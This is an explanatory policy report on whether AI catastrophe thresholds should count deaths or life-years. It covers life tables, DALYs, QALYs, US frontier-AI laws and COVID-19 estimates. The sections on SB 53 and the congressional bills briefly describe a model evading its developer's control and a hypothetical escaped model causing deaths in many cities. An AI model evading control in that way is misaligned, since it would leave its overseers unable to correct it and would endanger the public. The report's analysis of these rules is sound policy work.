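# Deaths or life-years lost: which unit to use for counting an AI catastrophe

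## What do deaths, life-years and healthy life-years count?

An AI catastrophe is a disaster that an AI system causes or helps to cause, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by knocking out the power supply of a large region. One common measure of the loss of life is the number of people killed, each counted as one whatever their age or health. Another is the total number of years those people would otherwise have lived, sometimes with a reduction for years in poor health. Laws that set thresholds for catastrophic AI risk generally count people. Both methods come from epidemiologists and health economists, who have long used them.

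Suppose one event kills 100 people aged 80 and another kills 100 people aged 25. The death counts are equal. But according to the official *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), an American aged 80 has an average of 9.4 years left to live, and an American aged 25 has 55.0. The first event therefore takes about 940 years of life and the second about 5,500, nearly six times as many.

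### Deaths caused are deaths moved earlier

Everyone dies, so the risk of death over a lifetime is 1 (Devleesschauwer, McDonald and colleagues, 2020, *Valuing the years of life lost due to COVID-19*). A disaster cannot raise that risk, so "deaths caused" always means deaths that happen earlier than they otherwise would have. A death count does not measure how much earlier. A death brought forward by a week adds one to the total, the same as a death brought forward by sixty years.

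Excess deaths are the deaths in some period above the number expected without the event, so the count depends on the length of the period. At the death rates in the US table, about 56 of every 100 people alive at 80 die before they reach 90, and about 96 die before 100. An event that kills 100 people aged 80 therefore causes about 100 excess deaths in the week it happens, but about 44 over ten years and 4 over twenty. Of 100 people alive at 25, about one dies in the next ten years and three in the next twenty, so if the event kills 100 people of that age, the count is still about 99 after ten years and 97 after twenty. The count falls much further for the older group because most of them would have died within that time anyway.

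A count of named victims avoids the problem because it includes the people the event killed, regardless of what would have happened later. Most official tolls work this way. But those people would still have died eventually, and life-years measure how much earlier the event made them die.

### The formula for life-years lost

Life-years lost, which epidemiologists usually write as YLL, are the sum over all victims of the further years each could have expected. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a guide for people who do these calculations, multiply the number of deaths at a given age by the remaining life expectancy at that age. Summed over ages:

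YLL = Σ (Dₐ × eₐ)

Here Dₐ is the number of people who die at age *a*, and eₐ is the average number of further years that people of age *a* live.

The second term, remaining life expectancy, comes from a life table. Statisticians build one by applying a single year's death rates, age by age, to an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns until all of them have died. Remaining life expectancy at any age is the total number of years the group lives beyond that age, divided by the number who reached it. In the US table for 2024, 98,783 of 100,000 boys reach age 20 and live another 5,668,761 years in total, an average of 57.4 years each.

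Turner and colleagues list subtracting the age at death from life expectancy at birth as an error in calculating life-years lost. US life expectancy at birth is 79.0 years, so this method gives a 25-year-old 54 remaining years, which is close enough, but gives an 80-year-old minus one. It fails for the 80-year-old because life expectancy at birth is an average that includes everyone who died young. Only 59% of the imaginary group are still alive at 80, and those survivors live to 89 on average.

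The table also assumes that today's 25-year-olds will face 2024 death rates when they are 60 and 80. If medicine keeps improving, 55.0 years is too low for them, while 9.4 is probably about right for people who are already 80. The ordinary calculation would then somewhat understate the gap between the two events.

### Whose life expectancy?

Analysts estimate the years of life lost to a death from the population's own life table, from a single standard table for everyone, or by counting up to a fixed age at which they treat a life as complete.

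The best-known standard table is the *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table*. It was produced by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), the research centre in Seattle that coordinates the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), an ongoing estimate of what people around the world die of and fall ill with. For each age, IHME used the lowest death rate observed in any place with more than five million people, so the table describes a population healthier than any that exists. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) uses the table to count about 69 lost years for a death at 20 and about 13 for a death at 80. The figure for a death at 25 must be about 64, because hardly anyone in the table's population dies between 20 and 25.

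With a fixed cut-off, the years lost to a death are the cut-off minus the age at death. If the cut-off is 75, a death at 25 counts as 50 years lost and a death at 80 counts as none. The cut-off is a convention, and researchers set it at different ages. *Epidemiologic features and potential year of life lost of scrub typhus*, a study of an infectious disease in China, used a cut-off of 90.

| Source of the remaining years | Years per death at 25 | Years per death at 80 | 100 deaths at 25 | 100 deaths at 80 |
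| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US life table, 2024 | 55.0 | 9.4 | 5,500 | 940 |
| GBD standard table | about 64 | about 13 | about 6,400 | about 1,300 |
| Cut-off at 75 | 50 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Cut-off at 90 | 65 | 10 | 6,500 | 1,000 |

Only the low cut-off counts no loss from the first event, even though its victims had more than nine years left to live on average. That may be tolerable for a health department looking for the causes of early death, but it makes the low cut-off a poor measure of a disaster's size.

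The other two sources disagree about which life tables to use, on grounds of fairness as much as accuracy. *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* used Dutch life tables because the study was meant to inform Dutch policy and those tables best represent what that policy could gain. Devleesschauwer and colleagues prefer a standard table. They note that women aged 75 in Singapore can expect to live 3.67 years longer than women of the same age in Scotland. People who accept that difference as a reason to count a Scottish death for less tend to object to doing the same within Scotland, where the most and least deprived areas differ by 2.91 years. The American figures raise the same difficulty. Remaining life expectancy at 25 is 61.5 years for the Asian population and 48.1 years for the American Indian and Alaska Native population. With separate tables, 100 deaths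 at 25 would count as 6,150 life-years lost in the first group and 4,810 in the second.

Devleesschauwer and colleagues also point to a paradox. A pandemic raises death rates, which shortens the life expectancies in that year's national table and so reduces the number of life-years the pandemic appears to have taken. A standard table avoids this because its life expectancies don't change with that year's death rates.

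They also argue that nobody can overestimate or underestimate life-years lost, because no one observes how long a victim would have lived, so there is no true value to compare the estimate with. That seems too strong. Once an analyst has defined what the number represents (for example, how long these particular people would have lived in the country where they died), some estimates are better predictions than others. If the victims were much sicker than other people of their age, the national average is a bad prediction. COVID-19 provoked this dispute. Still, a figure for life-years lost means little until one knows which life table produced it.

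Coarse age data can distort the count more than the choice of life table. Death records often give only an age band. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, using bands instead of single years probably makes little difference, unless the last, open-ended band starts early. But bands can be very wide. Madden used international data that put everyone from 15 to 64 into one group, and cautiously counted 25.68 years lost for each death in it, the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old. Under that rule, the 100 victims aged 25 would lose about 2,570 years instead of 6,400.

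### Adding illness and injury

So far the survivors have counted for nothing. Years lived with disability, or YLD, bring them in. Wyper, Assunção and colleagues (2021), in *Burden of Disease Methods*, a guide to measuring the harm of COVID-19, multiply the number of cases by how long the condition lasts, in years, and by a disability weight. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead. The disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, is then one lost year of healthy life, whether death or illness took it:

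DALYs = YLL + YLD

Suppose the first event is an outbreak that kills 100 people aged 80 and sends 1,000 others to hospital, all of whom recover from the infection. Wyper and colleagues give a weight of 0.133 to a severe infection on an ordinary ward and suggest an average duration of 7.79 days. The infections therefore add 1,000 × (7.79 ÷ 365) × 0.133, or about 3 DALYs, compared with 940 from the deaths. If each of the 1,000 then spends a year exhausted, in pain and depressed, a state with a weight of 0.219, that adds 219 DALYs and brings the total to about 1,160. If that state lasts five years, it adds 1,095 DALYs, more than the deaths do, although the death count is still 100.

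The sum above attributes all later illness to the event that started it. Turner and colleagues call this the incidence-based approach. Since 2010, the GBD study has preferred to count how many people are ill in a given year, regardless of when they first became ill. That suits a yearly survey of a population's health, but it would spread the harm of a single disaster over many years of statistics.

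The quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, reverses the DALY scale, so a year in full health is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0. It measures health that people have or gain, while the DALY measures health they lose. DALY weights come from GBD surveys that asked members of the public which of two people with different limitations was healthier, while QALY weights are based on what people would give up to avoid a condition. Oliver (2009), in *An explorative study of “preferred” health care decision rules*, used a common technique called the time trade-off. Respondents imagined living to 50 in an imperfect state of health, then said how short a life in full health would be just as good. An answer of 40 years gives the state a weight of 40 ÷ 50, or 0.80. That was the median weight for a state with some trouble walking and doing everyday activities, some pain and some anxiety. Individual weights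 ranged from 0.14 to 1.00, so the median's second decimal place is not very reliable.

If all the 80-year-old victims were in that state and would have stayed in it, each lost 9.4 × 0.80, or about 7.5 QALYs, for a total of 752. The total loss in DALYs is still 940, because the YLL part of a DALY counts every remaining year in full. In QALYs, unlike DALYs, the death of a sick person is therefore a smaller loss than the death of a healthy person of the same age. This is one of the main ethical complaints against the QALY.

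Young victims also lose some years in less than full health, since they would have grown old. Turner and colleagues cite English figures in which a newborn boy can expect 79.67 years of life but only 68.21 QALYs, and a newborn girl 83.33 years but only 68.24 QALYs. An analyst who adjusts for ill health when counting the losses of the old but not those of the young will exaggerate the gap between the two groups' losses.

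### Discounting future years

Economists usually count a benefit for less the later it arrives, and many of them apply this to health. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life that someone would have lived ten years from now counts as about three-quarters of a year, and one 55 years away as about a fifth. If *r* is the rate and *L* the number of years lost, the discounted loss is:

(1 − (1 + *r*)^−*L*) ÷ *r*

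With this discounting, a death at 25 counts as 26.8 years lost instead of 55.0, and a death at 80 counts as 8.1 instead of 9.4. The second event now counts as about 2,680 years lost and the first as about 810, so the ratio between them falls from almost 6 to 3.3. At a 5% discount rate, the ratio is 2.5. Discounting reduces the count most for young people because most of the years they lose are far in the future.

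Turner and colleagues report that guidelines for economic evaluation mostly recommend discount rates between 1.5% and 5%, with 3% the usual choice in global health. The GBD study stopped discounting in its 2010 edition and also dropped age weights, which had given less value to years lived in childhood and old age. In 2021, the World Health Organization advised presenting health benefits both undiscounted and discounted at 3%. Anyone comparing life-year totals from different studies should check the discount rates first, because a discounted total for young victims can be half the undiscounted one.

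### Putting a price on a life or on a year

Governments put a money value on deaths or life-years so they can weigh the benefits of safety rules against their cost. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total a population would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, they would prevent one expected death among them for a total of $10 million, which is the VSL. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person. The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is the corresponding sum for one expected year of life.

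Analysts commonly calculate the value of a life-year by dividing the value of a life by the years remaining. If the $10 million figure came from people aged about 40, who have 41.0 years left in the US life table, each year is worth about $244,000. *Estimates of the value of life lost from COVID-19 in Ohio* used a similar figure, $247,676 per year. *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America* discounted the remaining years before dividing, which gives a higher value per year. With a 3% discount rate, the value in this example would be about $427,000.

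If every year is worth the same $244,000, whoever loses it, then preventing a death at 25 is worth 55.0 × $244,000, or $13.4 million, and preventing a death at 80 is worth $2.3 million. The result matches the original $10 million only at age 40. If preventing a death is instead worth $10 million at every age, the value of a year has to vary, from about $182,000 at age 25 to more than $1 million at age 80. As long as people of different ages have different numbers of years left, the value per death and the value per year cannot both be the same for everyone. Regulators who have had to choose between the two have found the choice contentious.

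### When the two counts disagree

Often the two counts agree about which of two events is worse. The interesting case is an event A that kills more people than an event B and yet costs fewer years. Write D for the number of deaths in each event and *y* for the average years lost per death, so that life-years lost are D × *y*. Event A costs fewer life-years when

D_A × *y*_A < D_B × *y*_B

Dividing both sides by D_B × *y*_A gives

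D_A ÷ D_B < *y*_B ÷ *y*_A

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, the number of people A must kill for each person B kills for both to cause the same loss of life-years. The ranking flips when the ratio of A's deaths to B's is between 1 and the break-even ratio. If A's victims each lose at least as many years as B's, the break-even ratio is 1 or less and the ranking cannot flip.

A death at 25 counts as 55.0 lost years and a death at 80 as 9.4, so about 5.9 deaths at 80 equal one death at 25. If 500 people die at 80, 4,700 years are lost, fewer than the 5,500 lost when 100 people die at 25. If 600 die at 80, the loss is 5,640 years, which is more. The ratio is about 4.9 with the GBD table and 3.3 with US figures discounted at 3%. With a cut-off at 75 there is no break-even point, because deaths at 80 count as zero lost years.

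Converting losses to money at a uniform price does not produce a new ranking of events. A constant value per statistical life-year (VSLY) preserves the ratio of life-years lost between events, while a constant value per statistical life (VSL) ranks them by number of deaths. Including years lived with disability (YLD) complicates the comparison more, because the result then depends on how many people each event injures and for how long, as well as on the ages of the dead.

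Disasters rarely kill people of only one age, and mixing ages moves the break-even ratio closer to 1. If half the victims of an event are 25 and half are 80, they lose an average of 32.2 years each. The break-even ratio between this event and one that kills only 25-year-olds is 1.7.

In the US table for the whole population, remaining life expectancy ranges from 79.0 years for newborns to 2.2 years for people aged 100, so the victims' ages can change the life-years lost per death by a factor of at most about 36. An event that kills a hundred times as many people as another therefore also causes a greater loss of life-years, whatever the victims' ages, provided that the analyst uses that one table for everybody.

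## What do AI catastrophe thresholds count today?

The main American thresholds for AI catastrophes count people, and the usual number is 50. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to plan for the risk that one of their models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's version takes effect in January 2027, Illinois has passed a similar law, and members of Congress have copied the definition into a federal bill. The California definition and those modelled on it do not depend on the victims' ages.

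### The state laws

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces from the state's official version, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work with such a model play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

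- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude many deaths from the count. Suppose a hospital's AI system miscalculates drug doses and 60 patients die. On a plain reading, their deaths fall outside the definition because the system did not help with a weapon, commit anything like a crime or escape anyone's control. Or suppose a hacker uses a model to write malicious code, directs every step of the attack and blacks out a city in winter, and people die. Their deaths also seem to fall outside the definition, since a human supervised the attack and the list of weapons does not include cyber weapons. The law also excludes risks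 from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity.

The threshold doesn't specify a probability, so developers have to judge for themselves when a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured is large enough to be "material".

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The threshold for this planning is more than 50 casualties, and crossing it does not make a model illegal. For some reports, the threshold is a single casualty. If a developer loses control of a model and this causes a death or bodily injury, the developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services.

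An earlier California bill, SB 1047, referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, and for some kinds of harm it set $500 million in damage as an alternative. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that this version set the threshold at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The amended version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, lowered the number of people to "more than fifty" and added the single-incident condition. The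 definition in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is now the same as California's, except that it spells out the numbers.

New York seems to have lowered its threshold from 100 to 50 because it copied California's law, not because it had a new view about how many casualties make a catastrophe. Cooley notes that New York took the term "catastrophic risk" and the framework requirements around it from that law. The same amendment removed the first version's ban on large developers deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of the harm it defined. The law now covers smaller disasters, but it requires developers to disclose and report instead of prohibiting such releases.

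The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that Illinois has joined them. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compared the state laws while the Illinois law, SB 315, was still awaiting the governor's signature. It treats all three states' definitions of catastrophic risk as much the same, including the single-incident condition.

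### Bills in Congress

A discussion draft in Congress briefly dropped the single-incident condition. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), a long text that covers many subjects besides catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its definition of catastrophic risk largely follows the state laws but does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

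That omission could matter a great deal for harms spread across many small events. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused two deaths in each of 30 cities over a year, someone applying California's definition would have to decide whether these were 30 incidents or one. Under the draft, the 60 deaths could be added together. The omission matters less for an epidemic from one release of a pathogen, which would probably count as a single incident anyway.

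Obernolte's next bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), restored the condition. He proposed it with Representative Scott Franklin on 23 July, according to the news service Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but adds cyber weapons to the list. The hacker who blacks out a city with a model's help would therefore fall under the definition if that help was not publicly available.

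Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. Under the state laws, an incident with 60 casualties and one with 60,000 are both simply above the threshold. Weighing magnitudes requires someone to measure how far above it they are, and the FRONTIER Act's definition names no unit for this. Suppose a model could speed up the search for new drugs but could also help someone make a pathogen. An assessor might estimate the benefit in years of healthy life, as health economists usually do, and the harm in deaths. To compare the two, the assessor must first decide how many years a death takes away.

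Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

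A definition of catastrophe would matter more in bills like these, because it could help decide whether a model is released. But a power to block models need not depend on a number. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a November release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, gave no casualty or dollar figure. In it, Jacobs spoke of emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An official applying that standard could consider the victims' likely ages or ignore them.

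### Company policies and the European Union

AI companies have used much larger numbers in their own policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

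By October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers, and it leaked. According to Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, an article in the conservative magazine *The New American*, the draft set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though its casualty threshold was not what made it weaker. A low threshold makes a law apply to more events, but the law can still require very little of the developers it covers.

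Companies cannot observe casualties before they release a model, so they test what it can do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes levels of capability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. SB 53 similarly requires the largest developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A test may show that a model can guide a beginner through a step in making a pathogen. To connect that result to SB 53's figure of "more than 50 people", a developer needs a scenario with assumptions about who releases the pathogen, how it spreads and whom it kills. A developer that has built this scenario may already have enough information to roughly estimate life-years lost, although the law does not require it.

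The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach. Its definition of "systemic risk" covers significant effects on the EU market and actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of victims or sum of money. The Act's separate definition of a "serious incident" includes the death of one person, as well as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

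This wording can cover harms that a casualty count would leave out, such as a large-scale violation of people's rights. It would also let a regulator measure an effect on public health in deaths, life-years or DALYs. But it provides no figure to settle disagreements between developers and regulators about whether a risk is systemic.

| Threshold | Status | People | Money | Single incident only? | Dollars per person |
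| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Yes | $20 million |
| New York, RAISE Act, first version | Replaced in March 2026 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damages | No | $10 million |
| New York, RAISE Act, amended | In effect from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Yes | $20 million |
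| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill, since revised | Same as California | Same as California | Yes | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Company policy | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Not specified | Roughly $100 million |

The last column divides the money threshold by the number of people. The OpenAI figure is only an order of magnitude, since "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are both vague.

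None of these thresholds uses life-years, DALYs or QALYs. A legislator can explain a headcount in one sentence, and nobody needs a life table to apply it. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, considering how simple the definitions are to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, but the same criteria would favour counting people over counting years.

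### What counts as a casualty

Under the California definition, 51 deaths at age 80 cross the threshold and 50 deaths at age 25 do not. Based on the 2024 US life table, the older group loses about 480 years of life and the younger group 2,750. The definition does not account for how much more the younger group loses. This is a more serious flaw than the one-person difference, since any fixed threshold produces odd results for events just on either side of it.

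Equating serious injuries with deaths makes a bigger difference. The phrase "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" most naturally means that each dead or seriously injured person counts as one toward the same total. One death and 50 serious injuries would then meet the threshold, as would 51 serious injuries and no deaths.

It is unclear how bad an injury must be to count. SB 53 defines "property" and "model weight" but not "serious injury", and neither the RAISE Act nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act defines it. The term could be read broadly. For crimes such as battery, California's Penal Code counts a concussion or a broken bone as a serious bodily injury. A court would not have to use that definition for SB 53, but it might consult it.

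Suppose a severe infection from a biological weapon counts as a serious injury. If 51 people each spend about eight days on an ordinary hospital ward and then recover fully, they lose 0.14 DALYs in total, or about 53 days of healthy life, based on the disability weight and duration in Wyper and colleagues' guide to the burden of COVID-19. The threshold covers this event but not the deaths of 50 people aged 25, who lose 2,750 years in total.

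One reason to include injuries is that some survivors of a nerve agent or a severe infection never recover, and a count of deaths alone would leave them out. Another is that developers have to judge the risk in advance, when they may have little idea how many victims would survive. The problem with the current wording is that it counts every injury above an undefined level as much as a death.

Short summaries of these thresholds often get them slightly wrong. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's synopsis of SB 53 says it covers risks of "more than 50 deaths", though the full definition later in the same document includes serious injuries. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) has "50+ deaths or serious injuries", which would include an incident with exactly 50 casualties, but the bill requires more than 50. The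 one-person difference hardly matters, but leaving out the injured makes the law look much narrower than it is.

### Twenty million dollars per person

In practice, the definition treats 50 casualties as equivalent to $1 billion in property damage, because either alone is enough to make a risk catastrophic. That works out to $20 million per casualty. This figure is not a value of a statistical life (VSL), since nobody derived it from what people pay to reduce their risk of dying, and the legislators may never have intended the two numbers to be equivalent.

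The US Department of Transportation uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) to judge whether safety measures are worth their cost. In 2024 prices, it was $13.7 million per death prevented, whatever the person's age. At that value, 50 deaths come to $685 million, and it would take about 73 deaths to reach $1 billion. Two more years of inflation and wage growth would raise the VSL somewhat, but not to the $20 million at which 50 deaths would equal $1 billion. So if all the casualties are deaths, the casualty threshold is reached with less harm than the money threshold, by the department's standard.

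New York's first version implied $10 million per casualty, less than the department's value of $13.7 million per death, or $1.37 billion for 100 deaths. The amendment lowered the number of people but kept the same sum of money, which raised the implied value above the department's figure.

The comparison changes if all the casualties are injuries. The Department of Transportation values injuries as fractions of a death, and an injury it classes as "serious" counts for 10.5%, or about $1.4 million. Fifty of those come to about $72 million, but the laws treat them as equivalent to $1 billion in property damage, which is 14 times as much. The $20 million figure is therefore close to a regulator's value for a death but far above the value for most injuries.

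The money threshold also covers only damage to property or loss of it, and the Assembly committee lists a fall in share prices among the things that do not count. A long blackout might destroy little property but close factories and offices for weeks. It is arguable whether their lost income would count as a loss of "intangible property". OpenAI's policy refers to economic damage in general, so this question does not arise.

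The laws also don't add harm to people and property damage together. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property crosses neither threshold, even though its total cost would be $1.7 billion at the laws' implied rate of $20 million per person.

The $1 billion threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so its real value will gradually fall while the number of people stays the same. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what $744 million buys now, and the implied value of a casualty will have fallen to about $15 million in today's money. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the bill's computing, revenue and spending thresholds, taking account of inflation among other things, but not the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

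## How far apart were deaths and life-years in COVID-19?

COVID-19 killed mostly old people, many of whom were already ill. It therefore looks less severe in life-years than in deaths when compared with a disaster that kills people of all ages. Researchers disagree about how much less, with most estimates falling between 9 and 21 years of life lost per death. Some of that spread reflects real differences between countries, but much of it comes from different ways of estimating how long the victims would otherwise have lived.

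### Estimates that take account of the victims' health

Ahmadi-Abhari, Bandosz and colleagues (2025), in *Direct and indirect impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on life expectancy*, estimated that people aged 35 and over in 18 European countries lost 16.8 million years of life in 2020–2022, with an uncertainty range of 12.0 to 21.8 million. Their model tracked heart disease, dementia and disability in this population of 289 million. They ran it with the death rates that the countries recorded and compared the results with a run in which pre-pandemic trends continued. About 60% of the loss fell on people over 80, and nearly half of the years they lost would have been free of disability.

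The 16.8 million years include years lost to deaths from other causes, which may have risen because hospitals delayed other care. The 1.24 million registered COVID-19 deaths account for 11.6 to 13.2 million of the years, or roughly 9 to 11 per death. Dividing the full 16.8 million by the registered deaths would overstate the loss per death, at 13.5 years, because it would include years that other people lost.

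Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues give a range for COVID-19 deaths because several countries recorded fewer deaths from other causes than expected. Masks and distancing may have prevented some deaths, such as those from flu. Doctors may also have recorded COVID-19 as the cause when a patient would soon have died of something else. The researchers could not tell from the data which had happened, so they calculated the loss under each explanation.

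An American team got a somewhat higher figure per death. According to *Study Finds More Than 9 Million Excess Life Years Lost During COVID*, a release from the University of Southern California's pharmacy school (USC Mann), the US had 740,247 excess deaths between March 2020 and March 2021. The team simulated how long the victims would have lived, and in what health, given their age, sex, race and existing illnesses. It estimated a loss of 9.08 million life-years and 6.62 million QALYs, or 12.3 years and 8.9 QALYs per death.

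For *Quantifying the health burden of COVID-19 using individual estimates* (2025), Dutch researchers predicted each victim's life expectancy using linked administrative records on all 6.1 million people in the Netherlands aged 50 and over. They built survival models from the records for 2012–2018 and applied them to the people who died of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. The victims' life expectancy would have been about 28% lower, on average, than that of the rest of the population, but 20% of them had a higher life expectancy than the average for their age. In the American simulation, more than a third of the victims had an average or above-average life expectancy for their age, sex or race. COVID-19 therefore did not kill only the frail, though its victims were sicker than average.

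### Why the years per death differ

Estimates for the United States alone range from about 12 to 21 years of life lost per death. *Effects of covid-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality in 2020*, which covers 37 countries, gives 160 excess deaths and about 3,400 years of life lost per 100,000 Americans, or about 21 years per death. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, a cost-benefit study of the first wave, gives 13.8 years for each American who died of COVID-19 up to August 2020.

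| Deaths counted | Source of the remaining years | Years lost per death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excess deaths in 2020 (*Effects of covid-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality in 2020*) | World Health Organization standard life table | about 21 |
| COVID-19 deaths to August 2020 (*The benefits of coronavirus suppression*) | US life table for 2018 | 13.8 |
| Excess deaths, March 2020 to March 2021 (USC Mann) | Simulation that includes the victims' illnesses | 12.3 |

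The first estimate is the highest partly because of its life table. Standard tables increase the years lost per death by the largest percentage for old people. IHME's standard table gives about 16% more years than the US table for a death at 25, but about 38% more for a death at 80. The choice of table therefore matters more for a disaster that kills mainly old people than for one that kills mainly the young. Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues give the same reason to explain why their totals are lower than those of the Global Burden of Disease study.

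Counting excess deaths instead of confirmed COVID-19 deaths can also raise the average number of years lost per death. In *Impact of COVID-19 on excess mortality, life expectancy, and years of life*, Chan, Cheng and Martin (2021) estimated 375,235 excess deaths and 7.36 million life-years lost in the US in 2020, or almost 20 years per death. They attributed 83% of the deaths directly to COVID-19, but only 73% of the lost years. That is about 17 years per direct death and 31 per indirect death, so the indirect victims must have been much younger.

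Existing illness is harder to account for, because an ordinary life table ignores it. *Different approaches to quantify years of life lost from COVID-19* (Ferenci, 2021) used data on the illnesses of everyone who died of COVID-19 in Hungary. The usual calculation gave 10.5 lost years for each victim over 50. Adjusting for 11 long-term conditions lowered this by 12%, to 9.2, according to *Using Potential Years of Life Lost (PYLL) to Compare Premature Mortality*, a study of Romania that cites the result. *COVID-19* (Hanlon, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) adjusted for the type and number of victims' conditions and also found a fairly small reduction. *Years of life lost estimates cannot always be taken at face value* (Rubo and Czuppon, 2022) criticizes that study.

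*Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2024) argues that adjustments of this kind are probably much too small, because the data on illnesses and their severity are incomplete. This is plausible, since a record may show that someone had heart failure but not how advanced it was, and people with the same diagnosis can have very different prospects. The Dutch researchers had a large set of possible predictors, and their reduction of 28% is more than twice the Hungarian one.

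Ioannidis and colleagues also note that in Western countries, people who die of any cause have an average of about 9 to 12 years left according to the life table. A result of 10 years lost per COVID-19 death therefore doesn't show that the victims were healthy, since the same method would give about 10 years for ordinary deaths. The table assigns the same average life expectancy to 80-year-olds who will die this month and to those who will live to 95.

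Some of the variation is real, though. Spain and the US had almost the same rate of excess deaths in 2020, at 161 and 160 per 100,000 people. But *Effects of covid-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality in 2020* puts the loss at about 1,900 years of life per 100,000 people in Spain and about 3,400 in the US, almost 80% more. Both figures come from the same life table, so the difference must be due to the victims being younger in the US.

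The age pattern differs even more across a wider range of countries. Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and colleagues (2021), in *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries*, counted more than 20.5 million lost years by early January 2021, three-quarters of them from deaths before age 75. People under 65 account for only about 11% of the loss in the 18 European countries, while people aged 25 to 64 account for 54% of the lost QALYs in the American simulation. That gap seems too large for the victims' ages alone to explain. Counting in QALYs probably widens it, since poor health is more common in old age, and the two models may also divide losses between age groups differently.

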